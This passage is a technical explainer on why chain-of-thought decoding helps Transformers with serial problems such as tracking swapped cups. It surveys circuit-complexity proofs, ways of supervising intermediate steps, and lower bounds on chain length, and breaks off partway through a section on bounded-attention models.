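# Chain of thought in language models: why decoding intermediate steps improves sequential reasoning, and what supervision it takes

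## What a chain of thought is and how a Transformer decodes one

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named the technique and illustrated it with a school problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? A model answered 27 when it had to answer at once, but 9 when it first wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

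It is a little odd that writing intermediate steps helps, because the steps add no information beyond what the question already determines, and the same model gets the answer wrong without them. Researchers have asked why the steps help and what training examples or rewards a model needs before it can write useful ones.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. For example, the 12 words in the German title of an Einstein paper become 27 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

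Most large language models use a Transformer, a neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The network turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and adds a signal for the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier positions to each position's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately.

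Attention is a weighted average. Position i computes a query qᵢ from its vector, and every position j up to and including i supplies a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The layer scores each pair as qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the key vectors. It turns the scores into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and gives position i the sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. The better a position's key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the sum. If the text is a list of instructions, a query can pick out the next instruction on the list. Training sets the numbers that produce queries, keys and values.

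A forward pass is one run of the whole input through all the layers. It produces one next token, which the model chooses from the probabilities it computes at the last position. Engineers set the number of layers before training, and it is the same for every input. Vaswani and colleagues used six layers in each half of their translation model. An earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) gives a range of 12 to 96 or more.

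### Decoding, and why it matters that the stack has a fixed height

To write more than one token, the model goes round a loop. It picks a token, appends it to the input, and runs the longer input through the same layers again. Each round is a decoding step, and the loop continues until the model produces a token that marks the end. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, have a compact way to write this. Let f be the function that maps a string of tokens to the next token. Then

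f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot joins two strings. To run k decoding steps on a question x is to compute fᵏ(x). The weights inside f stay the same throughout, and only the string grows.

A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, but the number of decoding steps can grow with the problem. Most of the theory of chain of thought is based on this difference.

A longer question gets more arithmetic in a single pass, because there are more positions and each one uses information from all the earlier ones. But the number of layers still limits the longest run of calculations in which each needs the result of the one before, because a vector in layer 5 can draw on layer 4 and nothing higher, whatever its position. The top layer's results can get back to the bottom only if the model writes them down as a token, which enters the next pass at layer 1. Merrill and Sabharwal describe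 each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state". According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the depth of the network bounds the number of serial computations when there are no intermediate steps, and T steps can raise that number to T.

This limit results from a deliberate design choice. Older recurrent networks passed a state from each token to the next, so a text of n tokens took n sequential operations. Vaswani and colleagues cut that to a constant number per layer, which let many processors work on a text at the same time. This speeds up training, when the whole text already exists. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* points out that a Transformer in use still produces one word at a time, although its designers optimised the architecture for parallel work.

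### Five cups

Five cups, A to E, stand in places 1 to 5. Somebody swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4. Which cup ends up in place 5?

Direct answering means that the very next token has to be the answer. One forward pass must take in six swaps, work out their joint effect and produce the letter C. A model that uses a chain of thought writes the arrangement after every swap:

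| Places swapped | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 1 and 2 | D C E B A |
| 2 and 5 | D A E B C |
| 3 and 4 | D A B E C |

The last letter of the last line is the answer. To write each line, the model only has to find the previous line and the next swap, then copy the five letters with two of them exchanged. This job is basically the same for the six-hundredth swap as for the sixth, but the chain gets longer with every swap. Six swaps take 30 letters and a thousand take 5,000.

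The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each place comes up is not enough. After the first two swaps cup A is in place 5, but if those two were done in the opposite order it would be in place 3. A single pass can combine the first swap with the second and the third with the fourth in one layer, then combine those results in the next, instead of working from left to right. Each layer doubles the number of swaps it covers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that Transformers they trained on such problems do something close to this, and found no evidence of step-by-step simulation inside the layers.

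Six swaps take three rounds this way, and a thousand take ten, so a direct answer may work for a short list. But each doubling of the list adds a round, while the model's number of layers stays fixed. Combining two reorderings is also harder than updating a written line, because only 10 possible swaps can apply to a line, while there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 ways to pair two arbitrary reorderings of five cups.

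Versions of this problem appear throughout the literature. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives three examples, which are finding where ball 5 ends up after a list of swaps, tracking Python code that exchanges entries of a list, and following a story whose characters trade coins. In mathematics, this is the word problem of the group S₅, which is to find the product of a list of reorderings of five objects. It is called a serial problem because complexity theorists believe that no fixed number of parallel rounds can solve it for lists of every length, if the number of operations per round grows no faster than some fixed power of the list's length.

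*Statler* (2023) tested GPT-3 on the shell game with three cups. GPT-3 did better when it wrote the state right after each swap than when it wrote only the final state, and the gap grew with the number of swaps. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) trains a network that is not a Transformer on the game with five identical cups and up to 16 swaps.

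### How a model comes to write steps

The architecture doesn't require a model to write the lines of that table before it gives a letter. The easiest way to get them is through the prompt. A user puts a few questions with worked solutions ahead of the new question, or adds an instruction to think step by step, and the model then writes out steps of its own. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such worked examples by hand for most of their arithmetic tests. Prompting does not change the weights, so the model must already have most of the skill from its earlier training, especially pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text.

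The other methods change the weights. Demonstrated steps are training examples that contain the intermediate steps, such as the lines of the table followed by C. Trainers normally use them for supervised fine-tuning. They give the model a question and a target response that it did not produce itself, have it predict the response token by token, and adjust the weights to make the target tokens more probable, so the model learns to imitate the response.

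Answer-only supervision shows or checks only the final answer. When the answer is used as a label, the training example has the letter C directly after the question, and fine-tuning on it teaches the model to answer directly. When the answer is used to compute a reward, the model can write anything before the letter, including a chain of thought. Training with this reward is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes each response itself, including any intermediate steps. A reward function then scores the responses, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring ones more probable.

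Checking only the final answer is a crude way to grade reasoning. On a question with five options, a model that picks a letter at random earns the reward one time in five, and a chain with two errors that happen to cancel earns the same reward as a correct chain. When Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which Google's LaMDA model had reached the right answer, they found that two had done so by coincidence. Process supervision grades or rewards each step separately, so an error is penalised on the line where it occurs. This requires a person or an automated checker to judge every line, which is easy for cups and much harder for a mathematical argument in prose.

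Jurafsky and Martin describe current training as pretraining followed by supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A deployed model that writes good chains of thought has therefore usually gone through several of these stages, and its behaviour alone will not show which ones mattered.

Language models first learned to write intermediate steps by training on worked solutions. Wei and colleagues cite Ling and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on such solutions in 2017, and Cobbe and colleagues, who fine-tuned a pretrained model on them in 2021. Later in 2021, in *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained Transformers to write intermediate results, such as the carry in 29 + 57, into a "scratchpad". They reasoned that a model with a fixed number of layers cannot otherwise use more computation on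 a harder problem. In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting elicited intermediate steps without fine-tuning. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, which learned to use its chain of thought through reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose both with more of that training and with more time spent on each problem. DeepSeek-R1 followed in 2025, and developers now train models to write chains of thought by default.

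### What could explain the benefit

The candidate explanations are compatible with one another, which is part of what makes them hard to test.

The explanation that follows most directly from the architecture is that a chain of thought allows more serial computation. On this account, a model that answers directly fails on a long list of swaps because it has too few layers for the sequential steps required, and more training data would not help. The benefit of a chain of thought should then be largest on serial problems, grow with their length, shrink as models get deeper, and disappear if an experimenter scrambles the arrangements the model has written.

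Expressive power, learnability and the behavior of deployed models are separate questions. A proof can show that some setting of the weights would solve the cup problem with a chain, but training may not find that setting. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers from scratch to write chains for permutation problems. In the ordinary format, the skill did not carry over to problems longer than those in training. Even if a model can learn the method, deployed models might do something else on the questions people ask them.

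Another possible explanation is that the intermediate steps give the learner more information during training. The lines of the table show it how to get from the question to the answer, a method it would otherwise have to work out from the answer C alone. The learner would then need fewer examples. A model might even benefit from seeing the arrangements in training without writing them at test time.

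In their paper on inherently serial problems, Li and colleagues call this explanation natural but doubt that it is enough. They note that models also improve when told to think step by step, which gives no information about how to solve the problem, and when prompted with worked examples that contain wrong steps. Both observations come from models that were already pretrained, so they are little evidence of what a model needs in order to learn to write steps. The small models that Li and colleagues trained are a better test, because one group received hints but wrote no chain.

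The steps might also help by acting as a cue. Pretraining text includes textbooks and worked solutions, and a model that has begun to write in that style may draw on better parts of what it learned. If so, the steps should help even on questions with very little serial depth, and they should still help when a fair amount of their content is corrupted. Wei and colleagues tested a related idea by moving the chain to after the answer, and accuracy was about the same as with direct answering. That counts against the idea that worked examples in the prompt are enough to bring out the knowledge. The test doesn't show whether the model's own steps act as a cue, because they came too late to affect the answer.

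The same group also had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, to test whether extra computation alone would help, and it did not. This result doesn't really count against the serial account. The dots give the model more positions to compute in but no more serial rounds, because each dot is the same whatever the top layer has worked out and so carries no result back to the bottom layer.

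## Proofs that one forward pass is limited and that decoding steps lift the limit

If a chain of thought helps by adding serial computation, theorists should be able to prove two claims. The first is that no setting of the weights lets a Transformer with a fixed number of layers follow the cups directly through lists of every length. The second is that some setting lets it do so with a chain of thought. Theorists have proved the second claim for several idealised Transformers. They have also proved the first, but for the usual model the proof relies on an assumption that nearly all theorists believe but no one has proved. The proofs compare Transformers with Boolean circuits, which are much simpler.

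### Circuits and five classes of problems

A circuit is a network of gates with no loops. Each gate turns one or more bits into a single bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its only input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the work takes if every gate acts as soon as its inputs are ready.

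A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Complexity theorists study how fast the circuits must grow with n. The proofs involve five classes of problems. In the first three, the number of gates grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n.

- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. A gate can have any number of inputs.
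- TC0 allows majority gates too, again at constant depth. This is the formal version of "a fixed number of parallel rounds".
- NC1 allows only two inputs per gate and no majority gates, but the depth can grow in proportion to log n.
- L contains the problems that a step-by-step computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory, enough for a few counters.
- P contains whatever such a computer can solve in polynomial time.

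Each class contains the one before it. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0 because no AC0 family can compute majority. Beyond that, nobody has proved that any of these classes differ, not even TC0 and P.

### Why a forward pass fits into a shallow circuit

Each Transformer layer multiplies, exponentiates and divides numbers, and adds up as many as n of them, where n is the number of positions in the text. The circuit depth this requires depends on how many bits each number has. Theoretical work usually assumes about log n bits, just enough to write down a position. At that precision, constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do all of these operations. The addition requires majority gates because attention averages over n positions, and AND, OR and NOT gates alone cannot count that many things at constant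 depth.

One layer can therefore be computed by a circuit of fixed depth. A stack of L layers needs L times that depth, which is still constant. Wider vectors make the circuit larger but not deeper. So any problem a log-precision Transformer can solve directly is in TC0, as Merrill and Sabharwal had proved in earlier work.

With a constant number of bits, the bound gets tighter. Real hardware rounds after every addition, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a format with three significant binary digits, where 9 rounds to 8. In this format, (1 + 4) + 5 is 10, but 1 + (4 + 5) is 8. A running sum of ones stops at 8, because 8 + 1 rounds back to 8, so eight ones and eight hundred ones give the same total.

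Li and colleagues use this weakness to prove a theorem. They treat the running total as a finite-state machine. Adding the same number to two totals, with rounding, never reverses their order. Machines with this property cannot count, even modulo 2, and AC0 circuits can simulate them. A constant-precision Transformer that answers directly can therefore solve only problems in AC0.

Li and colleagues also proved that both bounds are tight if the vectors may grow polynomially with n. A single pass can then solve exactly the problems in TC0 at log precision and exactly those in AC0 at constant precision.

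### Why reordering five objects is hard

Swaps can compute the logical AND of two bits, which helps place the cups in this scheme. Three cups start in the order ABC, and x and y are bits. We swap the cups in places 1 and 2 if x is 1, then those in places 2 and 3 if y is 1, and then repeat both steps under the same conditions. If either bit is 0, the remaining swaps undo each other and the cups end where they started. If both are 1, the order changes to BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The final order therefore differs from the starting order exactly when x AND y is true.

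Barrington proved in 1986 that with five objects this trick can be nested to any depth, because one can choose the reorderings so that the result of one use is a valid input for the next. With three or four objects, the nesting fails after a few levels. A NOT needs only one extra reordering, and OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of gates makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of roughly 4ᵈ reorderings. If d is proportional to log n, the length of the list is polynomial in n.

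An algorithm that can compose any list of reorderings of five objects can therefore be used to evaluate any circuit in NC1. This problem, called the word problem of S₅, is NC1-complete. If TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no log-precision Transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can answer the cup question directly at every length.

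The same reasoning applies to school mathematics. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations are both at least as hard as any problem in NC1. A fixed-depth model that answers such questions directly would have to grow faster than any polynomial, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. They stress that these problems take only a modest amount of computation, and that the obstacle is the difficulty of doing it in parallel.

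### One token per gate

The positive half of the theory is that T decoding steps are enough to simulate any circuit of T gates. The proof by Li and colleagues is short enough to follow in full on their small example circuit, which has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Gate 3 is NOT x₁, and gate 4, the output, is x₂ AND gate 3.

Number the gates so that each comes after its inputs. The model writes one gate's value per decoding step, in that order. At every step it needs to know what type of gate comes next and where to find the inputs, and this information sits in the vector that the model adds for each position. Position 2, for example, has a vector that encodes "next: NOT of position 1". Attention uses the stored numbers to fetch the right bits, a feed-forward network applies the gate, and the result becomes the next token. On the question 0 1, it goes like this:

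| Position | Token there | Next gate, from the position vector | Bits fetched | Token written next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | NOT of position 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | AND of positions 2 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The answer is 1. On the question 1 1, the model writes 0 at position 3, then fetches 1 and 0, and answers 0.

Fetching works by matching position numbers, written in binary with +1 and −1 as the digits. The dot product of a k-digit number with itself is k, and with any other k-digit number it is at most k − 2, so a query containing the wanted position's number scores highest at that position. A circuit with T gates needs numbers of about log₂ T digits, so the vectors must lengthen slightly as the circuit grows, but the number of layers and the precision stay constant.

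In the circuit, the AND gate has depth 2 because it takes the NOT gate's output as input. When the model computes the AND gate, the NOT gate's value is already a token, which the model reads as input like the original question, so that value has depth zero. The AND gate therefore needs no more layers than the NOT gate did, and the same would be true of the last gate on a path of a thousand gates.

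With larger vectors and log precision, each step can do more. Li and colleagues proved that T steps then match a circuit of T + 1 gates, where each gate can be an entire TC0 circuit. In effect, decoding connects these parallel circuits in series.

This construction stores the program in the position vectors, so every problem and every input length needs a different model, which theorists call non-uniform. Trained models don't have a wiring diagram of the current problem in their position vectors, and the chains they write look nothing like a column of gate values. The chains in the constructions of Feng and colleagues are closer to practice because the model writes an ordinary worked solution. For an arithmetic expression, each line carries out one operation and copies the rest. Five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for linear equations, with five attention heads per layer and vectors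 whose length does not depend on the problem. The numbers are integers modulo a prime, so each one can be a single token.

### Running a Turing machine by adding tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, without the wiring diagram, a single set of weights can run a given algorithm on inputs of every length, though the precision has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length. They compare the transformer with a Turing machine, the standard formal model of step-by-step computation. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and one or more tapes divided into cells. At each step it reads the cell under its head, writes a symbol there, moves the head by at most one cell and changes state.

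Let TIME(t) be the problems that such a machine solves in about t steps, SPACE(s) those it solves with about s cells of tape, and CoT(t) those that some Transformer solves with t decoding steps. Here t can depend on the input length n. Their main result is then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n), and CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where the last bound ignores factors of log n.

A Transformer can't overwrite earlier tokens, so when it simulates a Turing machine, each token records only what changed at that step, which is the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. The contents of the tape aren't stored anywhere, so the model has to work out the symbol under the head from this record before it can take the next step. It adds up all the moves so far to find the head's position, looks for the most recent earlier step at which the head was in that position, and reads off the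 symbol written then.

Adding up the moves is awkward, because attention computes averages rather than sums. If the head is on cell 3, the model obtains 3/10 at the tenth token and 3/20 at the twentieth, and the two don't match. The layer-norm hash repairs this. Layer normalisation is a standard component of Transformers that subtracts the mean from a vector and rescales it to a fixed length. The model also computes 1/i at token i, and the hash of a pair is

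φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y).

At the tenth token the pair is (0.3, 0.1) and at the twentieth it is (0.15, 0.05). The mean of the four entries is already zero, so normalization only rescales them, and both vectors become (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20, which doesn't depend on the token's position. Two hashes have a dot product of exactly 1 if they stand for the same cell and less than 1 otherwise, so an attention head that picks the highest score finds the earlier visits to cell 3. A second hash, built from a quantity that falls as the text gets longer, breaks ties in favour of the latest visit.

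The upper bounds have simpler proofs. A Turing machine that imitates the Transformer runs n + t forward passes and reads up to n + t earlier positions in each, which takes about (n + t)² small calculations. To save memory instead of time, it can store only the tokens written so far, compute each new token with about log n cells of scratch space, and erase that space afterwards.

### What a given number of steps allows

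The value of a chain depends on how its length compares with the length of the question. These are the consequences that Merrill and Sabharwal draw for their log-precision model:

| Number of decoding steps | What becomes possible | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | No known example | Anything outside L |
| About n | Every problem that a finite-state machine solves, including the cups | Anything that needs more than about n² time or n cells of memory |
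| About n² | Finding out whether a directed graph has a path between two nodes | Anything that needs more than about n⁴ time or n² cells |
| Any polynomial | Everything in P | Everything outside P |

For the cups, a finite-state machine needs 120 states, one for each arrangement, and the chain is the list of states it passes through. With polynomially many steps, Transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal describe this as the first proof that a type of Transformer is equivalent to a standard complexity class. They add that running a large model for polynomially many passes is probably not practical.

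The first row shows that a logarithmic number of decoding steps adds little power in this theory. Li and colleagues showed why, with a tighter bound. Suppose that the tokens are bits, n is 1,024 and the chain has log₂ n = 10 tokens. There are then only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can test all of them in parallel. For each candidate, copies of the forward-pass circuit check whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. A model that always takes its most probable token writes exactly one chain, so exactly one candidate passes every check, and a final OR gate outputs that candidate's answer. The circuit's depth is still constant and its size has grown only polynomially. A logarithmic chain therefore stays inside AC0 at constant precision, and inside TC0 at log precision if the numbers are fixed-point. The construction fails for a chain of n bits because the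 circuit would have to test 2ⁿ candidates.

The theorem is about growth rates, so ten well-chosen tokens could still help a particular model a great deal. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens instead of two, a ten-token chain has about 10⁴⁷ candidates. That number is still polynomial in n, with an exponent of about 16, but a circuit that checks every candidate would not be an efficient substitute for the chain.

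### The separations that nobody has proved

For log-precision models, the claim that direct answering must fail assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) relies on the same assumption for a hardness result and describes it as widely believed but unproven. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, constant-depth circuits could solve the cup problem, but they might still be far too large for any real network to simulate.

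A proof does not seem close. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), theorists have no lower bound for any explicit problem against TC0 circuits deeper than a small constant, and lack strong ones even for circuits with three layers of threshold gates, which are closely related to majority gates. The AI-generated proofs of 2026 have not changed this. In November Anthropic published a machine-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns circuits made of additions and multiplications. Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. The following week, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the same blog, he advised readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

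One version of the separation needs no assumption. Consider lists in which every entry either swaps the cups in places 1 and 2 or leaves them alone. The two cups end up swapped exactly when the number of swaps is odd, so finding the final arrangement means solving the parity problem, which was proved decades ago to be impossible for AC0 circuits. A constant-precision Transformer of fixed depth therefore provably fails on the cups when it answers directly, but provably succeeds with a chain of about n steps.

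How reassuring this is depends on which precision you find realistic. Li and colleagues prefer constant precision because computers use 16 or 32 bits however long the text is. Kolaitis and Sengupta object that a model with constant precision can't spread its attention evenly over a long text, and that the resulting class is too small to tell different Transformers apart. A model with 16-bit numbers and a window of 256,000 tokens falls in between, since representing a position in that window takes 18 bits.

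### Idealised attention and what has replaced it

Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bounds hold for a broad range of Transformers, but their construction needs three idealisations. Attention must be "saturated", with equal weight on the best-scoring positions and none on the rest. Each position must attend only to earlier positions, not to itself. Each layer must be able to normalise a chosen part of its input vector, whereas a standard layer normalises the whole vector. Merrill and Sabharwal added the third requirement after David Chiang noticed that an earlier version of the paper did not match standard Transformers.

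The first idealisation is the most troubling, because real attention uses softmax, which gives every position some weight. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant brings softmax closer to the ideal, but the smaller the gap between the best and second-best scores, the larger the constant must be. For the layer-norm hash this gap is tiny. Cells 3 and 4 have a dot product of 0.997, where a perfect match would be 1. For cells 300 and 301 the dot product is only about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ below 1. A 32-bit number can't represent a value that close to 1, so the two cells become indistinguishable.

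Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) settled an open problem in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* by proving that softmax Transformers with a chain of thought can run arbitrary algorithms, given a position signal that depends on the distance between tokens. But Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that this construction needs a number of decoding steps that grows exponentially with the algorithm's running time, and a number of bits that grows in proportion to the running time.

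In Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, every entry of the model's internal vectors is −1, 0 or 1, and the model writes positions in binary across many entries instead of packing them into one very precise number. The best attention score then beats the next by at least 1/√d, where d is the length of the key vectors. The error from using softmax on n positions is at most 2n·e^(−β), where β is this gap after scaling. For 1,000 positions, an error below 0.01 needs a β of about 12. With keys of length 64, multiplying the queries and keys by 10 each achieves this. The layer-norm hash at cell 300 would need a factor in the hundreds of thousands.

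Rounding the attention weights adds some further error, which extra feed-forward layers correct by resetting any entry within a quarter of −1, 0 or 1 to that value. According to the paper, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for this construction for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The simulation takes a number of decoding steps proportional to the running time, as Merrill and Sabharwal's does.

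They give up the fixed size, because the depth and width of their model have to grow with the logarithm of the running time. This is partly because finding the latest visit to a cell now takes a binary search with one layer per digit. The same paper proves that logarithmic depth lets a model run any finite-state machine without a chain, and this includes the cups example. In this setting, the benefit of a chain therefore has to come from harder problems in P.

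The two theories imply different fixes when long chains fail, and Brösamle and Eckstein tested both. They trained small Transformers to imitate a search algorithm on difficult Sudokus. A six-layer model did badly on the longest chains, even though its training included chains of up to 16,384 tokens. Increasing activation precision from 16 to 32 bits, as the log-precision theory would suggest, made practically no difference. Increasing the number of layers from six to eight fixed the problem. This result covers only one task and one family of models, but it suggests that precision was not the bottleneck.

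A six-layer model also did well when it could write a summary every 512 tokens and continue from the summary alone. The matching theorem is that, with summaries, the model's size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the algorithm's memory use, however long the algorithm runs. Easy and hard Sudoku puzzles need about the same amount of memory. A larger model of this kind, trained only on puzzles that need at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between one and nine million tokens.

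A chain of thought helps only if the model has information about where tokens are in the text. Ahvonen and colleagues studied models with softmax attention, fixed precision and no position signal, in the original transformer design, where one half of the network processes the question and the other half generates the output. They proved that such a model's answers can depend only on how often each token occurs in the question, up to some maximum count. The model gives the same answer whether places 1 and 3 are swapped before or after places 3 and 5, so it cannot solve the cup problem however much it writes. If it never stops, its output eventually repeats a fixed sequence of distinct tokens. Logical formulas can produce the same output without feeding any tokens back.

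### Every length and every input

Theorems about TC0 describe what happens as n grows without limit. The impossibility result of Feng and colleagues, for instance, implies that for any fixed depth there is some problem size at which the model fails. It doesn't specify that size, which for large models may exceed the context window. Combining swaps in pairs takes 18 rounds for a list of 256,000 swaps, and a model with 96 layers has five layers for each round. As far as these proofs go, weights may well exist that let such a model directly answer every cup question that fits in its window. If it fails on a list of 50 swaps, the cause must be something other than the proven limit, such as what it learned in training.

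The proofs are also about the worst case. A model fails at a given length if it gets even one input of that length wrong, though it could be right on almost all the others. Bounds on average accuracy need different arguments.

Merrill and Sabharwal note that the upper bounds also limit what any training method can achieve, but the constructions do not show what a model will learn. For example, Brösamle and Eckstein concede that their theorem on running finite-state machines without a chain of thought is too optimistic as a guide to training, because Transformers have trouble learning these tasks in practice.

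## Proofs about how many steps a problem needs and what could replace them

With polynomially many decoding steps, a Transformer can solve every problem in P. But a polynomial can be n or n⁵, and every token takes time and money to generate. Theorists have therefore begun to treat the number of steps as a resource, the way complexity theory treats running time. They ask how many steps a given problem needs and whether something that takes less time and money could replace written steps.

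### More steps solve more problems

Let CoT(r(n)) again be the set of problems that some Transformer solves in about r(n) steps on questions of length n. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

for every ε > 0 and every reasonable r(n) that is at least n. The symbol ⊊ means that the right-hand set contains everything in the left-hand one and something more. For instance, there is a problem that n^1.01 steps can solve but no fixed multiple of n steps can.

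Hartmanis and Stearns proved such a theorem for running time in 1965, showing that Turing machines with more time solve strictly more problems. The usual proof needs a universal machine, which reads the description of another machine and runs it. Le and colleagues saw no clean way to make one Transformer run another like this, so they used the Turing machine theorem instead.

Merrill and Sabharwal's simulations place CoT(r(n)), the class of problems solvable with r(n) decoding steps, inside TIME(r(n)³), and TIME(r(n)⁹) inside CoT(r(n)⁹). More problems are solvable in time r(n)⁹ than in time r(n)³, so r(n)⁹ decoding steps must solve more problems than r(n) steps do. This argument is too coarse to show whether n² steps solve more problems than n steps.

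An old technique called padding closes the gap. Let r(n) = n and suppose, for contradiction, that n² steps solve no problem that n steps can't. Take any problem solvable in n³ steps, and append about m^1.5 stars to each question of length m. The padded question has length N, roughly m^1.5, so the original m³ steps are about N² steps. By the supposition, some Transformer solves the padded problem in about N steps. A Transformer given the original question can write the stars itself at the start of its chain and then solve the padded problem. This takes about 2·m^1.5 steps, which is fewer than m² once the question is long enough. Any problem solvable in n³ steps is therefore solvable in n² steps and, by the supposition, in n steps. Repeating the argument raises the exponent from 3 to 5 and then to 9, which contradicts the coarse result.

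Most of the paper's work is in handling the stars. Attention reads every earlier position, so the stars would otherwise disturb the original computation. The construction gives the stars attention scores so low that no token in the chain attends to them. It also copies the vector at the end of the question to the last star, where the chain begins.

The theorem assumes log precision and the same idealised attention and normalisation as Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 construction, plus position vectors that encode the length of the question. It doesn't assume any conjecture about circuits. Direct answering is the case of zero steps, so P contains a problem that no Transformer of this kind can solve by answering directly. The theorem doesn't show that the cups problem is one, and it gives no natural example. Padding can only lengthen a question, so the case of fewer than n steps remains open.

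### Bounds for parity, multiplication and graphs

A forward pass takes about n² operations, so a problem that needs time t(n) needs at least about t(n)/n² chain-of-thought steps. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that this bound is almost useless in practice, because virtually no specific problem in P has been proven to need more than time n. Researchers have made more progress with simplified Transformers in which information travels less freely.

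Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, assume unique hard attention, in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. The number of layers and heads is fixed. They are generous about everything else: the feed-forward networks may compute any function, the vectors may be as wide as necessary, and each input length may have its own model. Even so, the chain has to grow at least in proportion to the question:

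| Problem | Shortest possible chain, up to a constant factor | A chain that reaches or nearly reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | The parity after each bit |
| Middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers | n | About n log n tokens, using a Fourier transform |
| Median of n numbers | n | The lower half of the numbers in order |
| Whether a path joins two nodes, with e edges and v nodes | e log v | A breadth-first search |

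The parity bound is less obvious than it looks because, although a head reads only one bit, which bit it reads can depend on all the others. For example, a single head can compute the AND of a million bits by reading a zero if there is one.

Amiri and colleagues prove this by fixing some of the input bits to draw the heads' attention away from the others. Every vector in the network then depends on at most c of the bits that are still free, where c doesn't grow with n. Fixing at most c·H·L·k more bits determines every token in a chain of length k, where H is the number of heads per layer and L is the number of layers. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 bits are still free, c is 5, and the model has two layers with two heads each. Fixing at most 2,000 more bits determines a chain of 100 tokens, and therefore the answer. At least 7,000 bits are still free, and flipping any one of them changes the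 parity but not the model's answer, so the model must be wrong on some input.

The same theorem divides finite-state problems into those that need no chain in this model and those that need a chain proportional in length to the input. Tracking the cups needs a chain of the second kind, so writing one arrangement per swap is optimal up to a constant factor. Shortening the chain by a constant factor can still be useful. Small Transformers that the group trained on parity did well when the chain gave only every second or third intermediate result, but not when it skipped more.

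Tomlinson and colleagues use a model called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO, which limits communication across any point where the text is split in two. The computation on the second part receives only a summary of the first part, a bits long and made without access to the second part, and b tokens that it selects from the first part. The numbers a and b stay fixed as the text grows, but computation on either part is unlimited.

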